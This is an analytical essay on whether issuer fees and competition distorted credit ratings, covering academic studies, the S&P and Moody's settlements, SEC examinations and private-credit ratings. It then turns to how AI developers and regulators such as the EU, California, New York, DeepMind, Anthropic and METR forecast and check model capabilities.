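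*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. Fitch's average market share in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while in air, sea and road transport and pipelines it rose only from 12% to 15%. If competition improved ratings, the accuracy of S&P's and Moody's ratings should have improved more in real estate than in transport.

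Credit ratings appear to have become less accurate as Fitch gained market share. In industries where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, S&P's ratings of companies were 0.19 notches higher on average, equivalent to about one company in five gaining a notch. After Becker and Milbourn controlled for each company's finances and permanent characteristics, the effect was equivalent to about one company in nine gaining a notch. It was larger for heavily indebted companies, which care more about their ratings. Ratings were also less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded.

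The study's default figures compare industries where Fitch had a fairly low share of ratings with industries where it had a fairly high share. The ratios in the table are Becker and Milbourn's, and the default rates are derived from their estimates.

| Fitch's share of ratings | Speculative-grade companies defaulting within three years | Investment-grade companies defaulting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
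| 13% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 7.7 |
| 31% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.2 |

Where Fitch was strong, the ratio of speculative-grade to investment-grade default rates fell mostly because speculative-grade companies defaulted less often, so investment-grade ratings may not have been as weak a sign of safety as the ratio suggests. Rating inflation alone wouldn't lower the speculative-grade default rate. An agency that becomes more generous moves its safest speculative-grade companies up into investment grade, which should raise the default rate in both groups.

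Timing probably explains some of it, because Fitch's share was highest in the later years, and many of the companies rated then reached their third year during the calm before the 2008 crisis. In Becker and Milbourn's more careful estimates, which adjust for the year, the industry and the company's accounts, the power of ratings to predict default still falls by almost two-thirds between low and high competition. When they also let that power vary by year and industry, the effect of competition is only weakly significant. The test is based on 186 defaults, 40 of them by companies that had been investment grade three years earlier.

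Becker and Milbourn also found no evidence that Fitch had chosen to expand in industries where ratings were already rising or defaults were hard to predict. Fitch's market share wasn't related to an industry's profits or borrowing, and company accounts predicted default about as well where its share was high as where it was low. The bonds that Fitch rated had slightly lower ratings from S&P and Moody's than other bonds did, so Fitch hadn't simply picked the best borrowers.

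Rating shopping, as Skreta and Veldkamp describe it, is an unlikely cause, because S&P and Moody's rate practically every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. A company can add a Fitch rating but can't avoid the other two. Becker and Milbourn prefer an explanation based on reputation. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, an agency stays honest to protect its future income, and a strong competitor reduces that income. If the $10 million at stake in the earlier example fell to $5 million, the expected loss from inflating a rating would fall from $1.8 million to $900,000.

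Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. They argue that hidden differences between industries had produced the earlier result. Becker and Milbourn had controlled for permanent differences between industries, but that wouldn't account for differences that changed over time, such as an industry becoming safer as Fitch's share grew. The claim that competition raised corporate ratings is therefore in doubt. This dispute over average ratings doesn't settle the separate finding about defaults.

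In other markets, competition can improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn mention a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that ratings of insurers became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best. A second agency gives investors a second opinion, while a third may do little more than give issuers another choice. Neither study covers mortgage securities, where Fitch had been a major agency for years before the crisis.

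### How S&P won back business

Commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from loans on offices, shops and other business property, provide a better test for securitised debt. In 2011, a year after Dodd-Frank, S&P made a procedural mistake and lost access to a large part of this market. Several agencies usually rate each of these securities, so researchers can compare S&P's later ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same debt.

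Baghai and Becker's *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020) is one of the few studies to use the rating histories that SEC rules make agencies publish. After S&P lost business, it became more lenient than its competitors, and issuers began to hire it for more deals, though it recovered only part of what it had lost. If reputation worked as the agencies say, S&P would have won investors back with stricter ratings.

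This is unusually good evidence because S&P lost its customers through its own mistake rather than a change in property loans. Any general improvement in those loans should have affected every agency's ratings. Issuers might have returned anyway once the embarrassment faded. But S&P relaxed its standards after the reforms, when the SEC was examining it every year and its mortgage ratings were already discredited. Baghai and Becker conclude that optimistic ratings can help an agency regain market share after damage to its reputation.

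This also differs from what Toscano found for companies. S&P gave strict ratings where it rated nearly everything anyway, and generous ones where issuers could easily leave it out.

### Wrong ratings with no new fees to win

If fees cause agencies to inflate ratings, the agencies should stop when there are no more fees to win. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that there were no more fees to win in the subprime market from July 2007 to June 2009, yet S&P's ratings stayed far too high.

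| | 2006 | January–June 2007 | July–December 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New subprime mortgage bonds | $509 billion | $203 billion | $27 billion | $0.35 billion |
| New subprime CDOs | $182 billion | $113 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.1 billion |

By the end of 2007, the price of insuring BBB- subprime bonds against default implied losses of 71% to 81%. S&P downgraded thousands of securities in January 2008, but not by enough. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS named 257 subprime bonds that they expected to lose all their principal, and all 257 eventually did. At the time, S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade.

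Lucas was a UBS analyst at the time and had worked for Moody's, which he later rejoined. Many of his other comparisons measure S&P against UBS's forecasts, which could have been wrong. The 257 bonds are better evidence because their outcome is known.

Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts weren't good at judging credit. On this view, decades of issuer payment had let the agency earn money without judging credit well, its analysts had lost the skill, and banning issuer payment wouldn't bring it back.

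S&P might also have been slow because investment banks could punish it for downgrades by taking other business away. Lucas finds this unlikely because the banks had largely given up on subprime debt, their own analysts were publishing worse forecasts than S&P's, and many buyers of corporate bonds insisted on an S&P rating.

Lucas deals less well with the possibility that S&P was protecting its earlier ratings. Cutting a bond from AAA to CC within two years is in effect an admission that the AAA was badly wrong, and it gives investors evidence to use in court. He assumes that prompt downgrades would have helped S&P's reputation, but a firm may prefer to wait and hope that the bond recovers. Suppose a downgrade today lowers the agency's reputation by 10 points, while waiting lowers it by 15 if the bond fails and not at all if the bond recovers. Waiting then does less expected damage unless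 the chance of failure is above two-thirds.

This fits 2007 better than the summer of 2008, because in 2007 some people still thought a recovery was possible. By July 2008, prices implied losses of more than 90% on the BBB- bonds, so only an analyst who distrusted the market would have seen much point in waiting. Analysts who had originally rated the bonds might have been especially likely to distrust it.

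Issuers paid both Fitch and S&P. In December 2007 Lucas compared 815 subprime CDO tranches that both agencies had rated, and found that Fitch had downgraded them by an average of 8.4 notches and S&P by only 1.9. Fitch also had earlier ratings to defend, and that didn't stop it from downgrading them. But by Lucas's account Fitch fired most of the managers responsible for its structured ratings, while S&P moved its own to other jobs in the firm. If Fitch's dismissals came early enough, the people who made the downgrades may have had less reason to defend the earlier ratings.

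Lucas's evidence shows that ratings do not become accurate as soon as the fees stop. It has little bearing on why S&P gave the AAA ratings in 2005 and 2006, because the fees had not yet stopped and there were still hundreds of billions of dollars of new deals to win.

### Taking the choice away from issuers

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to stop issuers from choosing which agency gave a structured security its first rating. The proposal, by Al Franken, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, would have created a board under the SEC, with a majority of investor representatives, to assign an agency to each deal. The board could have used a lottery, a rota or some other method, and would have reviewed the agencies' performance every year. Issuers would still have paid for the first rating, and could have bought more from agencies they chose.

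The plan would have addressed the problem in Baghai and Becker's study, since S&P couldn't have won assignments from the board by being lenient to issuers. It would also have kept the advantage Bonsall found in issuer payment, because the assigned agency would still have worked with the issuer and seen its documents. The annual review was its weak point, because highly rated securities seldom default in good years, so the board might have rewarded a lenient agency for a decade before the losses arrived.

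Lucas objects that agencies with guaranteed work and fixed fees would cut their costs instead of improving their analysis. This is a good argument against a pure lottery, but a weaker one against a board that gives more work to the better agencies, provided the board can identify them.

The House and Senate negotiators removed the board from the final Dodd-Frank Act. They told the SEC to study the idea for two years and then, if it judged that assigning agencies was in the public interest, to set up Franken's system or a better one. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC never adopted a rule to assign agencies.

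The SEC had meanwhile tried a milder measure, Rule 17g-5. Since 2010 it has required the parties to a structured deal to make the data behind it available to agencies they didn't hire, so that a stricter agency could publish its own opinion. Lucas believes the rule has probably produced no such ratings, because nobody pays for them. Cuomo's agreement on upfront fees ran into a similar problem, because issuers had no reason to commission preliminary work from an agency they knew to be strict.

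Lucas instead proposes capping an agency's income from issuers at the amount it earns from selling research to investors. The large agencies earn about 20 times as much from issuers, so an agency would have to increase its research sales twentyfold to keep all its rating income. Investors would buy that much only if the research were good. But the rule would be easy to evade, since many large investors also issue bonds and could buy research in return for favourable ratings.

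The way rating agencies are paid came under scrutiny again shortly before the pandemic. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) describes two SEC advisory committees that were examining it. Four senators from both parties wrote to the SEC about it in February 2020, but issuers still choose the agencies that rate their debt.

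## What examiners and prosecutors found inside the agencies, from 2008 to 2026

Investigators with legal access to an agency's emails, committee notes and draft models can look directly for the motives behind its ratings. But they also choose which documents the public sees, which weakens this evidence. If a firm's staff write a million messages a year and ten are cynical, those ten can fill a report but reveal little about the rest. A document is better evidence when it records a decision and the reason for it, and better still when the agency later accepts that account.

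### The SEC opens the files

SEC staff published their first broad examination of Fitch, Moody's and S&P in July 2008. It covered subprime RMBS and CDOs from January 2004 onwards, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*. According to the SEC summary quoted in Corporate Law and Governance's *usa credit rating agencies sec report* (2008), none of the three had comprehensive written procedures for rating these securities. The agencies also left significant parts of the rating process undocumented and didn't always manage conflicts of interest properly.

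Poor records make an analyst's motive harder to establish. When an analyst overrides a model, a written reason helps an examiner tell judgement from favouritism. Griffin and Tang found that such overrides made CDO ratings less accurate, but nobody can later investigate why an analyst made a change that was never recorded.

At two of the agencies, staffing hadn't kept up with the number of deals. Two also issued ratings while questions raised in the analysis were still open, according to *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*, an article in the trade magazine Risk. An analyst might let such a deal through out of exhaustion or to please a bank.

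The article also quotes the examination's most famous email, in which a manager in a CDO group hoped to be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, cautioned against reading too much into single emails, according to the magazine CFO. That caution seems right for this email, which shows that the manager thought the CDO market was unsound but doesn't connect any particular rating with a fee.

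The same SEC examination looked at 368 CDOs and found that 11 arrangers, the banks that put the deals together, accounted for 92% of them, an average of about 31 each. The 12 largest CDO underwriters were all among the 13 largest RMBS underwriters. An agency that was strict about one bank's mortgage bond therefore risked losing dozens of later fees, some of them for rating CDOs. Bolton and colleagues describe this temptation to please repeat customers.

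In the SEC's press release, Lori Richards, who ran the commission's examinations, said that every firm had shortcomings and had agreed to broad reforms.

### What S&P and Moody's admitted

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a much longer account, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, in 2011. It concludes that the agencies' profits had come to rely on fees from issuing large numbers of investment-grade ratings. Even a Moody's managing director quoted in the report couldn't easily separate error from bias. Looking back, the director thought the firm's errors made it look incompetent, or as if "we sold our soul to the devil for revenue", or a bit of both.

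Richard Michalek, who had worked at Moody's, put more weight on incentives. In his June 2010 testimony, *Statement of Richard Michalek*, he called the flaws in the rating process "neither surprising nor unexpected" given the incentives facing competent people. Lucas, another former Moody's analyst, thinks the analysts at S&P weren't good at judging credit. Both accounts could be true of different desks at the same agency.

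The Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013, accusing it of defrauding investors over its RMBS and CDO ratings. S&P argued that its public claims of independence and objectivity were "puffery", the legal term for vague praise that no sensible buyer relies on, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in town. In July 2013, Judge David Carter rejected this argument because S&P's published policies made specific commitments about how its staff would behave.

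This defence fit poorly with S&P's 2002 statement to the SEC that its ratings business depended wholly on market confidence. If investors shouldn't have relied on S&P's claims to be independent, it is hard to see how fear of losing their trust could have kept its ratings honest.

S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, half for the federal government and half for 19 states and the District of Columbia. It didn't admit to breaking the law, but it agreed to a statement of facts with two important admissions:

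- When S&P decided how to test and introduce updates to its CDO model, it took into account how they would affect its business with issuers.
- In 2007, people at S&P knew that many loans behind the mortgage securities it was rating were delinquent and that losses were probable. S&P went on issuing and confirming high ratings without allowing for the downgrades it expected.

The first admission is direct evidence that commercial considerations influenced decisions about the model, but it doesn't show how much this raised ratings. A delayed update might have inflated a CDO's rating by one notch or by ten.

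Moody's settled in January 2017 for nearly $864 million, of which $437.5 million went to the Justice Department and the rest to 21 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged that it had rated some mortgage securities and CDOs by more lenient standards than those it had published, and hadn't told the public. The admission is clear evidence that investors were misinformed about what an Aaa meant, but weaker evidence about motive, since an agency might change a standard because it thinks the new one is better and neglect to announce it.

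Prosecutors and the firms negotiated the wording of both settlements, so the settlements probably understate what prosecutors believed. They are still harder to dismiss than an email, because the firms' lawyers agreed to the facts.

The penalties came late, which weakened them as a deterrent. A firm that discounts future money at 10% a year would have valued a guaranteed payment of $1.375 billion in 2015 at about $640 million in 2007, and nobody in 2007 could have been certain of the payment. The federal case rested on a 1989 bank-fraud law, not on Dodd-Frank's new liability provisions.

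### What the yearly examinations can judge

Dodd-Frank gave the SEC an Office of Credit Ratings, which examines every NRSRO at least once a year. The SEC staff's January 2025 report lists eight areas examiners must cover. They check whether the agency follows its own policies and rating methods, how it manages conflicts of interest, and how it applies its ethics rules. They also review its internal controls, its governance, its compliance officer's work, how it handles complaints, and its rules for staff who leave.

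SEC staff don't assess the quality of ratings or the methods behind them, because the law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of either. The report warns that registration isn't a "seal of approval". For example, if an agency's published method assumes that house prices never fall, an examiner can object to an analyst departing from the method but not to the assumption itself.

Even on this narrower test, the agencies often did badly at first. In the 2013 examinations, six of the ten agencies hadn't followed their own methods when rating, and nine hadn't kept adequate records of rating decisions, according to Carrier Management (2013). Four of the smaller agencies hadn't separated their analysts from their business staff. According to GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters*, another of the SEC's yearly reports described an agency that delayed downgrading several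 structured deals so that the issuers could restructure them first. Investors who bought in the meantime would have relied on ratings that the agency was already preparing to cut.

Some later findings look more like overload than favouritism. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) describes a large agency with so many transactions that it hadn't properly reviewed the terms of each one. It had to ask issuers for missing documents, and it withdrew a significant number of ratings for lack of information. A smaller agency assigned a rating and forgot to publish it until an investor asked four months later.

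The 2013 report named no firms, and neither did the two before it. An investor could learn that one large agency had ignored its own methods but not whether it was Moody's, S&P or Fitch, so the agency at fault couldn't lose business over the finding. The SEC does name agencies when it brings a case. The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists more than 20 enforcement orders between January 2015 and September 2024. These are some of the main ones.

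| Date of order | Agency | Conduct the SEC found | Payment to the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | S&P | Rated commercial mortgage securities in 2011 by a looser method than it had told investors, among other violations | $58 million |
| August 2018 | Moody's | Weak controls over the models behind its RMBS ratings | $15 million |
| May 2020 | Morningstar | Let analysts of asset-backed securities take part in sales and marketing | $3.5 million |
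| November 2022 | S&P | Sales staff pressed analysts over the rating of a mortgage security in 2017 | $20 million |
| September 2024 | Six agencies, including the three largest | Failed to keep work messages that staff sent through unapproved channels | $49 million in total |

The S&P cases are the most revealing because the conduct took place after Dodd-Frank. The first concerns the episode that led S&P to lose much of the commercial mortgage market in 2011. Baghai and Becker treat it as a procedural mistake, but according to the SEC's order, S&P had loosened its method without telling investors. In the second, sales staff pressured analysts seven years after the Act. However, S&P itself reported that incident to the SEC, which it might not have done in 2006.

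The 2024 orders matter because nearly everything known about motives inside the agencies comes from saved messages. An analyst who discusses a client by text on a private phone leaves examiners nothing to read, and after the settlements of 2015 and 2017, everyone in the business knew that an email could contribute to an expensive settlement.

British law regulates rating methods more closely, requiring agencies to validate them against historical experience. This includes back-testing, which means checking how a method would have performed on past data. The *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises agencies in the United Kingdom, focuses on what happens after an agency assigns a rating. The FCA expects analysts who review old ratings to be as senior as those who assign new ones, and the annual review to have controls at least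 as strong as those for new ratings. These rules might catch a lapse like S&P's failure to retest old mortgage bonds with its stricter model in 2006.

The FCA's review mostly restates the regulator's expectations and names no firms. The specific faults it reports are mainly inconsistencies in how agencies treat environmental, social and governance factors. It therefore shows little about how often British agencies let ratings become outdated.

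### Insurers and private credit

The same questions have returned in a new market, private credit, which consists mostly of loans that investment funds, instead of banks, make to companies. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, put the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. American life insurers are large buyers. Rosanes (2026), in *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook*, reports that nearly half of the bonds these insurers hold are now privately placed, meaning issuers sold them directly to selected investors.

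An insurer needs a rating for such a loan even if it has analysed the borrower itself. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, sorts investments into six classes. Classes 1 and 2 are investment grade, and an unrated loan goes into class 6, which requires the most capital. A "private letter rating", which the agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors, is enough to move the loan into a better class. The NAIC treats BBB ratings from all recognised agencies as equal.

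The number of privately rated securities held by American insurers rose from 2,850 in 2019 to 8,152 in 2023. These figures appear in press articles, mostly from the Financial Times, that the agency Scope Ratings (2026) filed with the European Union's markets regulator. Scope competes with the agencies in the articles and presumably selected the articles with that in mind. Small agencies such as Egan-Jones, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar DBRS rated 86% of the 2023 total.

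In 2024, the NAIC compared the private ratings with grades from its own securities-grading office. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average. The gap was 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. Raising a rating by 3 notches can move it from BB, which is junk, to BBB, which is investment grade.

The NAIC also looked at 109 securities that moved from its own grade to a private rating in 2023. The private rating was higher for about 80% of them and lower for 4%. In eight cases it was at least six notches higher, and small agencies had issued all eight of those ratings.

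Honest agencies could have produced some of these numbers. An insurer has little reason to pay for a private rating unless it expects a better grade than the NAIC's, so the 109 securities are the ones the NAIC was most likely to have graded harshly. This is the selection effect that Skreta and Veldkamp describe. Even if nobody had been dishonest, capital requirements would still be based on the more favourable opinion each time.

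Fitch, which issues more private letter ratings than Moody's or S&P, then cited the study in a report critical of KBRA and others. KBRA called the research "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch of using it to win market share. In May 2025 the NAIC took the study off its website for "further editorial work". The NAIC didn't identify an error in the figures, but the withdrawal is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

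The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which advises central banks, also warned in October 2025 that private ratings at American insurers might be systematically inflated, because small agencies face commercial pressure to be generous. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports research with similar findings. An analyst at one agency told the Financial Times that clients had brought in lists of companies rated BB by Egan-Jones or by HR Ratings, a Mexican agency. The analyst's own firm usually rated such companies CCC+ or B-, four or five notches lower. The remark is anonymous and comes from a competitor, but it is a firsthand description of rating shopping.

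The consultancy Absolute Strategy Research estimates that American life insurers would need another $30 billion to $35 billion in capital if the NAIC's office is right about the loans. Nobody yet knows whether the office is right, because private credit on this scale hasn't been through a long recession, so there are few defaults to count.

### Egan-Jones

Most of the criticism has fallen on Egan-Jones, which researchers have long used as their example of an investor-paid agency. In 2024 it issued more than 3,600 ratings with about 20 analysts, or about 180 per analyst, which is one every day and a half of work. Egan-Jones replied that its analysts have more than 13 days on average to rate a new deal, excluding subscription ratings and updates, which take less time. Both figures can be correct if each analyst works on many deals at once, but 20 analysts who spent 13 full working days on every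 rating could finish fewer than 400 a year.

Egan-Jones also defended its accuracy. For 1,170 issuers that it and another major agency both rated publicly in 2024, the average difference between their ratings was only 0.19 notches. This is good evidence about its public ratings, which anybody can compare with a competitor's, but little evidence about its private ones. The firm added that defaults on the private debt it rates have been far lower than its ratings would imply, but agencies could have made the same claim about mortgage bonds in 2006. Private lenders can also postpone a default by letting a struggling borrower add unpaid interest to the loan, a practice the Financial Stability Board says has become more common.

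Egan-Jones argues that it is independent because investors pay for most of its ratings. That argument was stronger for its old business, in which subscribers wanted to know a bond's risk before deciding whether to buy it. An insurer that already wants to invest in a loan has a reason to prefer a generous agency, because a high rating reduces the capital it needs. Opp and colleagues predicted this demand for regulatory relief, and it persists even when investors pay for the ratings.

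To limit dependence on any one client, the SEC bars an agency from rating debt at the request of anyone who supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. In late 2025 an insurance company asked Egan-Jones for so many ratings that the agency expected to exceed the limit and applied for an exemption. The SEC (2026) refused in March, noting that Egan-Jones had been subject to the rule since 2007 and that a 2022 order had found that it wilfully broke the rule. Egan-Jones had settled that order without admitting or denying the findings. It criticised the refusal and called the client's request unusual, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

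From 2011, the SEC gave KBRA and Morningstar several temporary exemptions from the same rule. It accepted more dependence on single clients so that the two agencies could grow in commercial mortgage securities and compete with the large agencies. The SEC now says those cases were different, partly because KBRA and Morningstar published their ratings and other agencies usually rated the same deals.

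On the day it refused the exemption, the SEC also opened proceedings on Egan-Jones's application to rate asset-backed and government securities. It had revoked the firm's registration for both in 2013, in a settled case over false statements about how long the firm had rated them. In its order, the SEC (2026) again questioned when the firm had started rating these securities. It also doubted whether Egan-Jones had the money and managers "to consistently produce credit ratings with integrity", citing findings from its annual examinations. Sean Egan, the chief executive, defended the firm's resources in a letter, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026).

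The SEC rejected Egan-Jones's application on 12 August 2026. This is the clearest case of the yearly examinations having consequences, but the refusal doesn't affect the business that caused the alarm. As Egan-Jones (2026) noted the next day, the firm keeps its registration for companies, insurers and financial institutions, and the NAIC still recognises its ratings. Bermuda, where many insurers hold their reserves, had removed the firm from its list of recognised agencies in January. Demand seems to have held up. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reported in November that Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts.

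### Ratings that outsiders can't check

Congress designed its disclosure rules for a business in which agencies published nearly all their ratings. Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) explains that private letter ratings usually come with a contract restricting who may see them. A private company may not want competitors to learn about its finances. But when the SEC refused Egan-Jones an exemption, it warned that outsiders can hardly spot a doubtful rating or agency if they can't see the ratings.

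An agency can still report totals that include its private ratings. KBRA's *Unpublished Ratings* (2026) says the firm uses the same methods and analysts for private ratings as for public ones, and includes both in its yearly performance study. KBRA found its private structured finance ratings slightly more stable than its public ones, at 97.7% against 96% on its own measure, though stability is weak evidence of accuracy.

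Outsiders can't use totals to repeat the tests that have revealed most about the agencies. Baghai and Becker's study of S&P, for example, needed several agencies' ratings of the same securities. For a private loan with one unpublished rating, only the parties and the insurance regulator have anything to compare. The NAIC is therefore the main check. In September 2026 it announced new checks on the ratings and valuation of insurers' private credit, according to *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026).

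European rules leave a wider gap, because the EU's regulation on rating agencies doesn't cover private ratings. In spring 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises agencies in the EU, asked for evidence by the end of May on whether the lack of transparency weakens investors' checks. William Cox, KBRA's chief rating officer, said the firm would welcome full regulation of its private ratings. In Britain, insurers may consult private ratings but not use them in place of their own analysis. Several lenders and insurers left meetings with British regulators in early 2026 expecting pressure to publish more private ratings, although the Financial Conduct Authority disputes that account.

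## Where AI developers already forecast the capabilities of their own models

AI developers also make forecasts that outsiders can rarely check. As of December 2026, very few laws require a developer to predict what a model will be able to do. Most AI rules depend on how much computing power a developer uses or on tests of a finished model. Forecasts matter more in the safety policies that developers write for themselves.

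### Europe

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission publishes a list of the models but doesn't score developers' predictions.

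A developer can usually make this forecast from its own plans. For example, if it has reserved 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, the run will take about 4 × 10^25 calculations and pass the threshold after about two weeks. The developer knows this before the run starts, but not whether the finished model will be able to help somebody make a biological weapon.

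That harder question comes up in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter sorts each serious risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and decides which safeguards each tier needs. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the developer must explain its assumptions.

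The estimate goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public sees at most a summary of the developer's safety framework, without commercially sensitive details. The Code does not require anyone to compare the estimates with what happened later. The AI Office could do so, because it receives each new version of the framework, but it would have few results to compare. A developer with three tiers for each of four risks could cross at most 12 tiers. The developer also defines the tiers and decides whether a model has reached one.

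### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The law doesn't require any of these documents to predict what the next model will be able to do.

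A developer that volunteers a forecast takes a small legal risk. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a developer would probably not be penalized for an honest, reasonable forecast that turned out wrong.

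New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed at the signing brought it close to California's law and, like that law, it doesn't require capability forecasts. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them every year. That office could look at developers' past predictions, but it has no duty to.

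### The companies' own policies

Some company policies contain implicit forecasts. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework sets "alert thresholds" for test results somewhat below the level the company considers dangerous. An alert means that a model might reach the dangerous level before the company tests again.

Suppose the dangerous score on some test is 80, and scores have never risen by more than 10 points between tests. An alert at 70 is safe only if that pace holds. If progress doubles in speed, a model could go from 65 to 85 between two tests without triggering the alert. A company that relies on this alert is in effect predicting that capabilities won't grow faster than they used to.

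Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, openly relies on forecasts in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a "voluntary framework". One of the policy's thresholds applies when the company expects AI to double the pace of progress, even if it hasn't observed this yet.

| Rule or policy | What the developer predicts | Who receives the prediction | What the public sees | Required scoring |
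|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether training will pass 10^25 calculations | European Commission | A list of models | None |
| EU Code of Practice | When a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | AI Office | At most a summary | None |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing about future capabilities | – | Framework and risk summaries, with redactions | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nothing about future capabilities | – | Similar to California | None |
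| Google DeepMind's framework | Whether a model may become dangerous before the next test | The company | Some test results | None |
| Anthropic's policy | Whether AI will double the pace of progress | The company and some outside reviewers | Conclusions, with redactions | None |

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace at which the company's models improve doubles, so that they make two years' worth of normal progress in one. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the doubling counts only if it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

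The policy applies the second test if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling. Including expectations makes sense because benchmarks measure finished models. By the time their scores show faster progress, the faster research has already happened, so a company that waited for the scores would add its safeguards late.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time.

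- August: Anthropic publishes a risk report stating that AI has sped up its research by less than a factor of two.
- 26 October: It files Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before such a sale. It warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- 2 November: It amends the filing to admit that this has already happened in the past, and adds that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
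- 9 November: It releases Claude Mythos 5.2 and judges, with some uncertainty, that this model doesn't meet the threshold.
- 10 November: It amends the filing again. It now considers the threshold met, citing its overall pace of improvement and "what we expect from future models".

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But the forecast in the filing is too vague for anyone to score, even with full access to the company's later results. As Zinner points out, Anthropic doesn't name the future models it has in mind, or give the size or date of the acceleration it expects.

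Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Under the policy, it plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and dangerous behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and more risk reports with outside review. In the November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, and it put three new versions into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent revisions may well improve a safety policy, but they make it harder to judge an old forecast against a threshold that has since changed.

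### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had more access to Anthropic's evidence than any other outsider who has published on it. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

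METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before | Months of old progress in one year |
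|---|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 times | 24 |

We can't tell from these data which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. The drop to 1.4 is especially awkward. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

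The policy also depends on why progress sped up. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant because the threshold depends partly on whether the trend will continue.

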